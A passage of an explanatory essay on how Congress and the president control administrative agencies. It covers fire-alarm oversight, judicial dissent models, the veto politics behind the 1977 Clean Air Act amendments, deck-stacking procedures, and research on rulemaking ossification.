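In a variant of Cameron and Gordon's model, suppose an official is 60% sure that acting is the right choice. Mistakes are exposed 40% of the time if the official acted, but only 20% of the time if the official did nothing. Acting then carries a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% risk of exposure, and doing nothing carries a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% risk. An official who cares only about avoiding exposure will do nothing, even though acting is more likely to be right. At 90% confidence, the same official would act, because the risks would be 4% and 18%. One-sided alarms therefore do the most damage when officials are least certain.

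### Too many alarms

Even an honest complaint takes work to assess. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) studies this problem in the courts. A higher court can't check every decision below it, so it looks for signs that a case deserves review, such as a dissent from a judge on the lower court. In the paper's model, dissenters never lie, because a review would reveal the facts of the case and a false dissent would achieve nothing. But a truthful dissent might concern a serious violation or a trivial one, and the higher court can't tell which until it has reviewed the case.

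Suppose the two courts disagree about half of all cases. In those cases, the cost to the higher court of a wrong ruling ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the lower court gains most from the violations that the higher court minds least. A review costs the higher court anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely, and a reversal costs the lower court 0.5. The model then gives these results:

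- If nobody can dissent, the lower court follows the higher court's wishes only in the worst 13% or so of the disputed cases.
- If a judge would dissent only from the worst half of violations, a dissent would trigger a review half the time. That is enough of a threat to make the lower court comply in the whole worst half, and the judge never actually has to dissent.
- If the judge dissents from every violation, the average dissent concerns something milder. The higher court reviews only 36% of them, and the lower court complies only in the worst 28% of cases.

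More complaints can thus mean less obedience. Beim and colleagues find that even a dissenter with exactly the same preferences and burdens as the higher court will dissent too often, because the dissenter focuses on the case at hand and ignores the damage to the credibility of dissents in general. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the ideal informant is one the legislature knows shares its preferences. But when the legislature has little attention to spare, it may do better if that informant finds complaining slightly burdensome.

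A test in the US appeals courts, where a panel of judges decides a case first and the full court occasionally rehears it, supports part of this account. According to LSE's *Judicial dissents from ideological allies in lower court cases are more likely to lead to en banc review* (2015), a dissent of the kind the theory treats as credible raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the panel and the full court were ideologically far apart, and by about three points when they were close. The full court seems to have taken dissents more seriously when it had more reason to suspect a serious violation. The study doesn't test whether frequent dissents reduce compliance, and judges who write signed opinions for other judges are unusually good informants.

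### What penalties do false complainants face?

Lupia and McCubbins's protection against lies depends heavily on the penalty for lying. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, complained that they were not very clear about what that penalty would be. He suggested that, for an agency that misleads Congress, they might mean a court reversal, bad publicity, a hostile hearing or a loss of funds. Imposing some of these also burdens Congress.

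The main penalty Lupia and McCubbins describe for outside groups is losing access, since a lobbyist who misleads a busy member of Congress may not get another meeting. This should restrain a trade association that expects to come back every year, but hardly a rancher who writes to Congress once in a lifetime. Bawn similarly distinguishes organized interests, which have reputations to protect, from unorganized ones. Legislators therefore have more reason to believe the groups that already find it easiest to complain. An honest rancher may need documents or an ally with a reputation to be taken seriously.

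Asimow also objected to the argument that burdensome procedures are useful because legislators can learn from an agency's willingness to go through them. Taken to its limit, that argument would justify more hearings, detailed answers to every comment and several rounds of review, all of which delay useful rules along with harmful ones. In the worked example, the agency at 0.3 gave up a proposal that the legislature would have welcomed, which is a small instance of what worried Asimow.

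Asimow's remaining objections concern what happens after legislators hear a complaint. Notice and comment gives a law's opponents the same chance to complain as its supporters, and the better organized side is likely to have more influence. The legislators who respond are those in office at the time, and they may not want what the enacting coalition wanted. They could believe a complaint that the agency has departed from the original deal and still approve of the departure.

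## Why is detecting a violation not enough to reverse it?

McCubbins and colleagues argued in 1989 that even if every legislator knows exactly what an agency has done, the coalition that passed the law may be unable to restore the policy it agreed on. Once the agency's decision takes effect, it becomes the new status quo and stays in force unless a new law replaces it. Some members of the coalition may prefer the agency's policy to the original one, and if a new law needs their consent, they can block it.

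### A worked example

In a simple example, limits on a pollutant range from 0 (no limit) to 10 (the strictest possible limit). The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each prefers policies closer to its own favorite. The old policy was 0, and a new law sets the limit at 5. All three prefer the new law, even the House, which is 2 away from it but was 3 away from the old policy. Any further law also needs the consent of all three, since the example assumes that Congress cannot override a veto.

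If the agency implements 7 instead, the House and Senate both want to return to 5, but the president prefers 7 and vetoes a bill to restore it to 5. The president originally accepted 5 because the alternative was 0, but the alternative is now 7.

If the agency implements 9, all three want a correction, since even the president finds 9 too strict. But the president prefers 8 and will reject anything below 7, because 7 is as far from 8 as 9 is. All three prefer 8 to anything stricter, so they will settle between 7 and 8, depending on how they bargain. The policy therefore ends up at least 2 points from the original law, even though all three saw the violation and agreed to correct it.

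| Agency implements | Laws that could replace it | Who blocks a return to 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 6 | Nobody |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | The House |
| 4 | None | The House |
| 7 | None | The president |
| 9 | 7 to 8 | The president |
| 10 | 6 to 8 | The president |

In general, an agency is safe from new legislation, and from any punishment that requires a new law, as long as its policy lies between the positions of the outermost players who can veto a bill, in this case 3 and 8. The more these players disagree, the more freedom the agency has. If the House and the president had both wanted 5, any departure from 5 would have united all three players against the agency.

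A larger violation can also be easier to correct. The president would accept 6 in place of 10, but nothing below 7 in place of 9. An agency that wants the strictest limit it can keep should therefore choose 8, which nobody can change, rather than a more extreme policy that would provoke a new law.

### Two dimensions, and majority voting

Most laws settle more than one question. In McCubbins and colleagues' version, politicians care about how strict pollution rules are and how far they favor established factories over new ones. The favorite policies of the House, the Senate and the president form a triangle. Any change from a point inside it moves policy further from at least one of them, who will veto it. If the agency moves policy outside the triangle, all three can gain from a correction, but the correction they agree on depends on where the agency has moved it. They would probably agree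 on the original law again only if the agency had restored the policy that the law replaced.

The same thing can happen without vetoes. Suppose three legislators decide by majority vote, and one of them acts as the committee, making proposals that the others can only accept or reject. The committee member passes a bill with one colleague's support. The agency then implements a policy that this colleague prefers to the bill, so the colleague won't vote to restore the bill. The committee member instead passes a different bill with the other colleague's support. In the paper's example, the committee member and the first colleague both end up worse off than if the agency had obeyed.

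### The case of clean air

McCubbins and colleagues illustrated the argument with air pollution, where they thought the courts rather than the agency had upset the original bargain. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards and the states to write plans for meeting them. According to Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, the EPA's 1971 rules in effect accepted a plan as long as the state's air met those standards. A region with very clean air could therefore admit new factories until its air was only as good as the standard required.

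The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, relying on the Act's stated purpose, "to protect and enhance the quality of the Nation's air resources." In May 1972 a federal judge ordered the EPA not to approve plans that allowed significant deterioration of clean air. The Supreme Court split 4–4 in *Fri v. Sierra Club* (1973), which left the order in place. In 1974 the EPA wrote rules that sorted clean regions into three classes. They allowed small increases in pollution in Class I (mainly national parks and wilderness), moderate increases in Class II, and increases up to the national standards in Class III.

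The new policy's restrictions on building in clean regions protected established industry in the North because, as Weingast (2011) points out, they raised the cost of growth in fast-growing areas, especially the South and West. McCubbins and colleagues argued that this suited the House, where members from industrial districts wanted both cleaner air and protection for existing factories. They expected the Senate to like the policy less, since thinly populated states with clean air have more weight there, and the president to like it least. The Nixon administration did propose abolishing the requirement. But McCubbins and colleagues argued that no law could restore the original bargain, because the new policy was closer to what the House wanted.

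Later events broadly fit this account. The House and Senate passed different bills in 1976, but Senate opponents blocked the compromise between them with a filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. In 1977 Congress adopted the EPA's three classes, with limits that mostly resembled the agency's, according to *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), from the Environmental Law Reporter.

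In the same law, Congress also changed policies that nobody with a veto wanted to keep. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that federal facilities did not have to apply for state pollution permits. Both chambers disagreed, and the 1977 law reversed the ruling. Congress also relaxed the limits on car exhaust. Carmakers could not meet the limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile due to apply to 1978 models, and they faced shutting down their production lines. The House and Senate both wanted to relax the limit but disagreed about how far, and they settled on 2.0 grams through 1980 and 1.0 from 1981.

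### Did the courts really upset a bargain?

The clean air case supports the theory only if Congress had not meant to protect clean regions in 1970. McCubbins and colleagues thought the courts had surprised Congress, partly because legislators argued about the requirement for five years afterward. The judge's opinion in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972) gives reasons to doubt that Congress was surprised. A 1970 Senate report said that where air was already clean, officials should reject any plan that failed to keep it so "to the maximum extent practicable." Senior officials told Congress the same year that the new law would not allow clean air to get worse. Before the judge ruled, the chairman of a House subcommittee and the vice-chairman of a Senate subcommittee both disputed the EPA's reading of the law.

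McCubbins and colleagues replied that the Senate report went on to allow deterioration where no alternative was available, which they took to mean that new factories had to use the best available pollution controls. Both readings seem possible. If McCubbins and colleagues are right, a fire alarm led a court to impose a policy that Congress had never agreed to. If the judge was right, the EPA's 1971 rule was the violation and the Sierra Club's lawsuit worked as a fire alarm.

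As McCubbins and colleagues noted, the 1977 law doesn't show whether Congress had always wanted the courts' policy or wrote it into law because the House would not give it up. This makes the case weaker evidence for their theory, since a policy that Congress had always wanted would have survived too.

Senate votes in 1976 suggest that the House may not have needed to block anything. One senator proposed barring federal standards stricter than the national ones while a commission studied the issue, which would have temporarily restored something close to the EPA's 1971 policy. The Senate rejected this 74 to 17. Two better-known attempts at delay also failed, by 63 to 31 in the Senate and 199 to 156 in the House, but they are less informative because both would have left the EPA's 1974 rules in force during the study. Senators may have had tactical reasons for their votes, but the 74 to 17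 margin suggests that they had little desire to return to the old policy.

The policy also changed, although McCubbins and colleagues wrote that the final law differed little in substance from the 1974 rules. *Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, another account of the program, says that Congress generally tightened the requirements and made it harder for states to reclassify regions. The EPA had allowed pollution in Class III regions to rise to the national standards. The 1977 law capped increases there at roughly half the level of those standards, by Garrett and Winner's figures. If every change had hurt someone with a veto, Congress could not have passed the stricter rules as a separate bill. But they were part of a huge bill, in which a politician who lost on clean regions could gain on cars. Jimmy Carter had also replaced Gerald Ford as president. Ford had supported postponing legislation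 on clean regions, while Carter signed the 1977 law and praised it.

On balance, the clean air case shows how a court decision can become the starting point for later legislation, but it is much weaker evidence that Congress wanted to reverse the decision and couldn't.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

McCubbins and colleagues assumed that politicians and the agency deal with each other only once, and they acknowledged that repeated dealings could change the result. In the example, returning from 7 to 5 leaves the president 2 worse off. Suppose the president also wants a bill next year that is worth 3, and thinks there is an 80% chance that Congress will kill it in retaliation for a veto. The expected loss from a veto is 2.4, which is more than 2, so the president accepts the correction. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 1.5, so the president vetoes it. Congress may want next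 year's bill too, which makes the threat harder to believe.

The agency also has to know what everyone wants. Suppose it sets the limit at 8 because it expects the president's support, but the president wants 6. The president would accept anything down to 4, so the coalition could move the limit back to 5. An agency that is unsure where the president stands has reason to stay closer to the law, which makes the safe range smaller in practice than it looks on the line.

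Congress can override a veto if two thirds of each chamber agree, so the outcome depends on the last member needed to reach two thirds. If that member wants 5.5 in both chambers, Congress can move policy from 7 back to 5 whatever the president thinks, and the agency is safe only up to 5.5. McCarty and Poole's *Veto Power and Legislation* reports that Congress overrode 104 of the 1,448 regular vetoes between 1789 and 1992, or about 7%. That rate is an imperfect measure of how often Congress could override, because presidents may avoid vetoes they expect to lose and Congress may not bother to pass bills it expects the president to kill. Still, it suggests that ignoring overrides is a reasonable simplification. Filibusters make reversal harder, because they let a minority of senators protect the status quo.

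Congress's control of spending gives it more leverage than it has in the example. If the House and Senate add a rider to a large spending bill that forbids the agency to enforce anything stricter than 5, the president can't veto the rider without losing the rest of the bill. But this works better against an agency that does too much than one that does too little, because forbidding inspectors to spend money will not make them inspect more mines.

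The power to fire the agency's head changes the result most, and it mainly helps the president. Suppose the agency sets the limit at 4. The House would block any law to raise it, but the president could replace the agency's head with someone who will set it at 8. The House and Senate would both object, but the president would veto any law reversing the change. The president could do the same to an agency that had faithfully set the limit at 5. McCubbins and colleagues concluded that Congress has more reason than the president to care about an agency's structure and procedures.

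Congress can also weaken its own influence over an agency by involving more committees in oversight. Clinton and colleagues (2014) found that when it did so under a president from the opposing party, it had less influence than the president over the agency's policy. But presidential control can also benefit Congress. Using a formal model, *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* (Wiseman, 2009) found that both branches can gain when the president reviews an agency's rules. The agency adjusts its proposals to reduce the effect of the president's review, and Congress may prefer the adjusted proposals.

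Courts can get around the vetoes because they can strike down an agency's decision without the consent of the House, the Senate or the president. But they don't necessarily return policy to the original deal. Wiseman and Wright (2020) found that courts regularly rule against agencies and block policy changes even when the agencies are doing what Congress and the president want.

A coalition can lose what it bargained for even if the agency obeys. Callander and Krehbiel study how a policy's effects change as the world changes, while politicians with vetoes can block an update. If new technology made a limit that once worked like a 5 work like a 7, the president in the example would have the same reason to refuse a correction.

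### Acting before the fait accompli

These complications qualify the original claim, but it is still often much harder to reverse a decision that has already taken effect than to prevent it. New policies also gain supporters over time. A company that has spent millions on equipment to meet a stricter rule may not want its competitors to escape the expense.

Prevention is easiest to agree on before anyone knows which way the agency will stray. Suppose that, without safeguards, the agency in the example is equally likely to end up at 3 or 7. On average, the policy would then be 2 away from the House's favorite and 3 away from the president's, the same distances as at 5. The Senate, whose favorite is 5, would always be 2 away. If the House and the president dislike risk, all three therefore prefer a guarantee of 5, but once the agency has settled on 7, the president no longer wants that guarantee.

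Politicians also have to worry about each other. After the law passes, the president gains by urging the agency toward 8, while the House gains by urging it toward 3. Their efforts may partly cancel out, and the agency can play them off against each other. McCubbins and colleagues therefore thought members of a coalition would agree to constrain themselves as well as the agency.

The simplest safeguard is to write the exact policy into the law. When legislators don't know enough to do that, McCubbins and colleagues recommend procedures that make the agency move slowly and in public, so that the coalition can respond while the original policy is still in force. In the example, a warning alone would not be enough, because the president would veto a bill to stop the agency from implementing 7 even if the agency announced its plan a year in advance. The House and Senate would need a tool that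 doesn't require the president's signature, such as a requirement in the original law that the agency justify the change with evidence that their supporters can challenge in court.

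## How do procedures stack the deck, and do they steer agencies as intended?

If an agency must justify its decisions with evidence, people who have the evidence gain influence over those decisions. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast built on this observation in a 1987 article (summarized in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*), proposing that much of administrative law exists to help politicians keep control of policy. Constituents and courts do part of the enforcement, and agencies find it hard to pursue policies opposed by the groups the procedures favor.

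In their 1989 article, McCubbins and colleagues described two ways that procedures steer agencies. Procedures affect what information an agency has and how heavily it must rely on that information. They also slow the agency down, which gives politicians time to step in before its decision takes effect.

### How procedures shift influence

Under the law in 1989, a company had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it, but the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. Suppose a regulator studies 100 substances and can show that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but the other 60 remain uncertain. On the same evidence, companies could sell 30 of the substances if they were drugs and 90 if they were chemicals, because the burden of proof determines whether they can sell the uncertain 60.

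How much an agency relies on industry for information also depends on its budget and the standard of evidence that courts apply. An agency with its own laboratories can set a pollution limit without much help from industry if judges ask only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious. An agency that has little money and must support its claims with substantial evidence depends on what companies choose to tell it about their costs.

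Congress can also pay for poorly organized groups to take part, such as consumers who each stand to lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In 1975, it authorized the Federal Trade Commission to make such payments.

Standing, the right to bring a case in court, determines whose lawsuits an agency has to worry about. Without it, the Sierra Club could not have challenged the EPA over regions with clean air. If only companies can sue over factory permits, the agency risks a lawsuit when it refuses a permit but not when it grants one too easily. If neighbors also have standing, it risks a lawsuit in both cases.

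Such rules can affect an agency even if it never loses in court. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999), McNollgast, the joint name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, argues that an agency will give up a policy it could defend if defending it would cost too much. Suppose the law calls for a limit of 5, and the agency wants 9 and gains 1 for each point it moves toward 9. Defending a departure from the law costs 0.25 times the square of its size. The agency does best by choosing 7, which gains it 2 and costs it 1. If opponents win the right to cross-examine its experts and the cost doubles, its best choice is 6. The procedure has halved the drift without anyone in Congress noticing a violation.

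Other procedures mainly slow agencies down. In formal rulemaking, which agencies now seldom use, an agency must hold something close to a trial before it can issue a rule. For some of its rules, the Food and Drug Administration had to announce that it was considering a change, invite comments, publish a provisional rule and invite more comments. It then had to hold a hearing at which opponents could cross-examine witnesses, show substantial evidence for its choice and explain why it had rejected the alternatives.

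Politicians can use the time they have gained to add an appropriations rider before the agency changes its policy. McCubbins and colleagues add that spending bills make agreement easier because they cover so many programs at once. Suppose an agency is preparing three changes. The House would gain 3 from the first, the Senate would gain 3 from the second, and the president would gain 3 from the third. Each would also lose 2 from each of the other two changes. Whoever gained from a change would block a bill that stopped only that change. But if one spending bill stops all three, each player gives up a gain of 3 and avoids losses of 4, so all of them can accept it.

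### Mirroring, deck-stacking and autopilot

McCubbins and colleagues expected agencies to have three features if politicians designed them for control. The first is mirroring, in which the agency's procedures reproduce the political pressures that shaped the law. Groups that fought over the bill get a place in the agency's proceedings. The coalition that passed the law may not know what pollution limit it will want in ten years, but it knows whose views it wants the agency to consider.

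Deck-stacking gives the groups the coalition favors more influence in those proceedings. Suppose environmental groups want a limit of 8 and manufacturers want 3. If the procedures give environmental groups 60% of the influence and manufacturers 40%, and the agency settles on the weighted average, the limit will be 6.

Autopilot means the agency's policy changes when the groups' preferences change, without Congress having to pass a new law. If cheaper filters lead the manufacturers to accept a limit of 5, the weighted average rises to 6.8. McCubbins and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a group that fades away and stops using its procedural advantages. If the environmental groups disbanded, the agency would hear only from manufacturers and the limit would fall to 3 (or 5, with the cheaper filters). McCubbins and colleagues think politicians would hardly mind, because politicians' preferences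 follow their constituents'.

This last step is doubtful. An environmental group may disband because nobody wants to pay the dues, even though its former members still want clean air.

### What Congress did in 1977

The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments changed how the EPA makes rules as well as what the rules require. The House wanted to replace the arbitrary-and-capricious test with a substantial-evidence test, let opponents cross-examine witnesses at hearings, and let either chamber veto an EPA rule. McCubbins and colleagues argue that elaborate procedures like these favor established industry, which has the relevant information and the money for lawyers. Standards for new plants would mostly govern factories that did not exist yet, so those factories had nobody to represent them. At House hearings, groups representing established industries supported most of the changes.

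The Senate had proposed nothing similar, and negotiators from the two chambers removed much of the House plan. The final law had no substantial-evidence test and no one-chamber veto, and it allowed written rebuttals instead of cross-examination. But it required the EPA to keep a detailed public file on each rule, including the data behind it, comments of central relevance, and the drafts the EPA sent to the White House budget office. The Senate also insisted on a simple process for reviewing state plans, which contained most of the rules for existing factories.

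Car warranties produced a similar fight. The 1970 law required carmakers to guarantee pollution-control devices for five years or 50,000 miles. Independent mechanics feared that carmakers would insist on maintenance by their own dealers. The House voted to shorten the warranty to 18 months or 18,000 miles and to let the EPA lengthen it only if the Federal Trade Commission agreed. The commission had warned that the warranties could harm competition, so this veto would probably have decided the issue in the mechanics' favor. The Senate wanted to keep the longer warranty, and Congress compromised on two years or 24,000 miles without the veto.

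Congress also used studies to influence the EPA. It created a National Commission on Air Quality with four members of Congress and seven members of the public whom the president appointed. No more than a third of the commission could have an interest in a regulated business. The EPA also had to explain any important difference between a proposed rule and the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences. An opponent could then use the academy's report against the EPA in court.

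This history shows that legislators cared a lot about procedure and often saw whom a proposal would help. McCubbins and colleagues report that most attempts to favor particular constituents failed because other legislators recognized the threat to their own goals. But the history doesn't show that the procedures Congress adopted changed the EPA's later decisions. One House proposal also fits the theory poorly. It would have let courts overturn a rule for a procedural mistake only if the mistake had probably changed the rule significantly. That would have protected the EPA from the industries that the other House proposals supposedly favored.

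### Did politicians or judges create these procedures?

Many legal scholars offer a simpler explanation, that courts developed administrative procedures to treat people fairly and Congress then wrote them into law. McCubbins and colleagues accept that courts created many of the procedures to protect individual rights, but point out that Congress often requires more than the courts do.

McNollgast tests the two explanations against the history of the Administrative Procedure Act. A conservative coalition in Congress passed the Walter–Logan bill to restrain the New Deal agencies, and President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed it in 1940. In 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act passed by voice vote with support from both parties. If the aim was simply fairness, it's unclear why supporters of the New Deal opposed procedural limits in 1940 and accepted them six years later.

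McNollgast argues that the New Dealers' political prospects had changed. After Roosevelt died in 1945, they expected to lose the presidency, and procedures that made policy hard to change would protect what they had achieved. They also trusted the courts more, because the judiciary had changed during 13 years of Democratic presidents.

McNollgast doesn't claim that fairness was unimportant. A procedure that is fair as well as politically useful is more likely to survive in court and in later Congresses. The timing fits the political explanation, but the two bills had different provisions and a world war came between them. Comparing 1940 with 1946 therefore can't show how much of the change came from fear of a Republican president.

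### Protecting a law from future politicians

The New Dealers were worried about coalitional drift, a change in what the politicians in power want after a law has passed. Horn and Shepsle (1989), in a commentary on McCubbins and colleagues' article, objected that protecting a law against bureaucratic drift can expose it to coalitional drift, and vice versa. Close political control keeps officials obedient, but it also lets the next politicians in power redirect them. Giving officials long, fixed terms makes it harder for later politicians to interfere, but also for the coalition that passed the law.

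For example, suppose a coalition wants a limit of 5 and can create either a controlled agency or an insulated one. A controlled agency will set whatever limit the politicians in power want. An insulated agency will follow its own officials, who prefer 6.5, so its limit will always be 1.5 away from the coalition's. If there is a 40% chance that the coalition will lose power to politicians who want 2, the controlled agency's limit will be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 away on average, so control is better. If the chance is 60%, the average rises to 1.8, and insulation is better.

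Procedures partly avoid this trade-off, because neither the agency nor a new president can change a statutory procedure without a new law. But someone has to enforce the procedure, and McNollgast concedes that judges sometimes try to impose their own policy preferences.

MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, consider statutory deadlines as another response. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its legislators have less reason to fear that the president will lead an agency astray, but they know that their control will end. A deadline can push the agency to write its rules before then. Procedures that slow down a hostile agency also make such a deadline harder to meet.

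Controlling an agency can also limit how much it uses its expertise. Bawn's 1995 study of procedures, according to Wikisum, describes a choice between uncertainty about what an agency will do and uncertainty about which regulation would work best. In the example of the 60–40 split, the groups' demands keep the limit near 6. That is reassuring if the coalition mainly worries about what the officials want, but it's a problem if new research shows that a limit of 2 would protect health just as well.

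### Do legislators design agencies for control?

Some studies test whether legislators design agencies as the theory predicts. *Political Transaction Costs and the Politics of Administrative Design* examines whether coalitions try to make it hard for their successors to change an agency's policy. It measures conflict between Congress and the president, conflict within the coalition, electoral turnover and party dominance. These factors significantly affected agencies' structure and procedures and how they were monitored.

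Huber and Shipan (2002) studied a different form of advance control in *Deliberate Discretion?*. They measured how much detail legislators impose on an agency by the length of statutes. US state legislatures tended to write longer laws on Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, when the opposing party held the governorship, provided that legislators had the time and resources to do so. Huber and Shipan also found evidence of strategic choices in the labor laws of parliamentary democracies.

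Political conflict does affect statutes and agency design, as we would expect if legislators use them for control. But studies of legislators' choices can't show that the choices worked. A long statute may leave out the one instruction that matters, and officials may ignore clear instructions. Legislators also have motives other than control. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, notes that they may want to claim credit, avoid blame or help campaign contributors, and that each aim may call for a different design.

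### Can agencies turn the procedures to their own advantage?

Agencies have considerable discretion over how they carry out a procedure. Rachel Potter argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that they use this discretion to protect their rules from political opponents. An agency can write a proposal that is hard for outsiders to follow, choose how long people have to comment, and hold back the final rule until the political climate improves.

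These tactics are also evidence that procedures sometimes constrain agencies, which would otherwise have no reason to go to such trouble. But the tactics weaken the early warning that McCubbins and colleagues hoped for, because notice doesn't help legislators much if their supporters find the important sentence on page 400 after the comment period has closed.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) recounts that the Interior Department for years decided for itself how far notice and comment applied to it. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about public property, and the department argued that this covered most of its work because it manages federal land. A court later agreed, but by then the department had come under pressure to follow the procedure anyway. It issued ten final rules through notice and comment in 1954 and 35 in 1955, and in 1958 it adopted a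 general policy of using the procedure where feasible. Yackee and Yackee suggest that the department reaffirmed this policy in 1971 to head off a change in the law, which would mean that the threat of legislation influenced the department without Congress having to pass any.

### Who won under Medicare's new fees?

In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) tested whether a procedure helps the groups that a law is supposed to benefit. Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people, had paid doctors since 1966 according to what it considered reasonable charges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare*, payments rose rapidly and fees often didn't reflect the resources a service required. In 1989 Congress ordered a new fee schedule, which took effect in January 1992 and generally favored family doctors over surgeons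 and other specialists.

The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, published its proposed rule in July 1991 and the final rule in November. If notice and comment stacked the deck as intended, the agency should have been more responsive to the doctors the reform was supposed to help. Balla found that it was instead more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall.

This result refutes the idea that notice and comment automatically favors a law's intended beneficiaries. It is weaker evidence about procedures that Congress designs for a particular program, because notice and comment is a general procedure that Congress did not create for family doctors. Asimow also pointed out that notice and comment gives a law's opponents the same chance to be heard as its supporters.

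The agency's concessions to the losers may also have been small compared with the change Congress had already required. Suppose a law is meant to move $100 million from surgeons to family doctors, and complaints persuade the agency to move only $90 million. The agency has responded more to the surgeons, but the coalition still gets 90% of what it wanted. Balla cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the regulations two weeks after the agency proposed them.

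Mirroring makes the finding even harder to interpret. If surgeons took part in the politics behind the 1989 law, a procedure that reproduced those politics would give them some influence too. Supporters of the theory could then explain a concession to the winners as deck-stacking and a concession to the losers as mirroring. To make the theory testable, they would have to predict which groups the procedure would favor and by how much.

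### How much do procedures slow agencies down?

Delay gives politicians time to react, but it also holds up rules that the coalition wants. Legal scholars use "ossification" for the claim that procedures have made rulemaking so slow and expensive that agencies can't issue the rules the public needs. They mainly blame the courts, which since the 1970s have often taken a "hard look" at whether an agency explained its decision, considered alternatives and answered important comments. White House reviews and congressional requirements add to the work.

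Yackee and Yackee tested this claim using Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. They found 2,792 separate proposals and 2,718 final rules, some of which came from the same proposal. They compared proposals from before 1976 with later ones.

| Interior Department rules | Proposals from 1950–1975 | Proposals from 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
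| Final rules issued within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period than in 1955–1975. Only 17 rules in the study took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was mixed and fairly weak. The longer documents may even have helped the public, because in a 1959 final rule the department might say only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented," without revealing what anyone had said.

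The number of rules an agency issues is a poor measure of how much procedures hinder it, because that number also depends on how much work Congress gives the agency. Rulemaking at the Fish and Wildlife Service grew by more than 170%, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The service might have issued still more rules under simpler procedures. Yackee and Yackee also couldn't count the proposals that officials never made because they expected too much trouble.

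The slower pace fits McCubbins and colleagues' argument that procedures give politicians time to intervene. But nearly nine out of ten proposals still became final rules, so politicians seldom used that time to stop one altogether. A count of completed rules can't show whether politicians persuaded the department to change some of them, the department anticipated their objections, or politicians weren't interested.

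Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had looked at the wrong rules. Most of the thousands of rules issued each year are uncontroversial, and Pierce agrees that agencies can issue those quickly. The problem concerns the roughly 100 rules a year with the highest economic stakes, so a study of one department's routine business could easily miss it.

Pierce also objected that Yackee and Yackee started measuring too late. Agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal, because a court may reject a final rule that departs too far from it. Pierce cites a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rules, which found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and another year and a half before issuing it. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a rule that took two years after the proposal would have taken more than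 seven years in all. But the 90 rules set limits on toxic air pollution, and there is little reason to expect the same ratio for a rule about signs in a national park.

Pierce also argued that courts had begun to burden rulemaking well before 1976, and that two Supreme Court decisions in the 1970s removed some of that burden. If so, the earlier period is a poor example of rulemaking without heavy procedures. But Pierce acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied a large set of the most important rules, so the evidence for ossification came mostly from studies of one or a few rules at a time.

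Other research gives some support to Yackee and Yackee. A review on Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any relationship between White House review and how long a rule took. It also cites a 2000 study that looked at 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies and concluded that judicial review did not significantly keep the agencies from achieving their goals.

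Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. Their results suggested that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, though the effect may weaken or reverse as a proposal gets older. That could reconcile some of the evidence, since procedures might do little harm to an ordinary rule while helping opponents delay the few that are already in trouble.

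### Has procedure become an obstacle to government?

The argument over delay has recently spread beyond administrative law. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued that American governments struggle to build housing, railways and clean energy partly because earlier reforms gave opponents so many ways to delay projects. A lower court had found a federal agency's environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah inadequate, although it ran to more than 3,600 pages. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with the agency and told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases.

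For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies across all 50 states. The answers suggested that the agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, and Yackee and Yackee concluded that fears about procedural oversight may be exaggerated.

The survey doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers rules, while Klein and Thompson write mostly about construction. A state may write its housing regulations in six months and still take years to approve an apartment building. Agency leaders can also report how many rules they issue more easily than they can identify the useful ones they gave up.

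Procedures that protect the status quo can favor either more regulation or less. In 1983 the Supreme Court prevented the Reagan administration from dropping a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. McNollgast thinks the New Dealers wanted this kind of protection in 1946. But under such procedures, a later majority with good reasons to change a policy faces the same obstacles as an agency trying to escape its mandate.

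People have long complained about these obstacles. In the 1970s a Senate committee surveyed about 1,000 lawyers who practiced before eight major federal commissions, and they mentioned undue delay more often than any other problem. McCubbins and colleagues noted that a series of official reports had recommended simpler procedures without addressing why Congress and the president kept ignoring the advice. If the deck-stacking theory is right, the groups that benefit from the delay have supporters in Congress who would rather keep it.

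## What have hearings and audits achieved?

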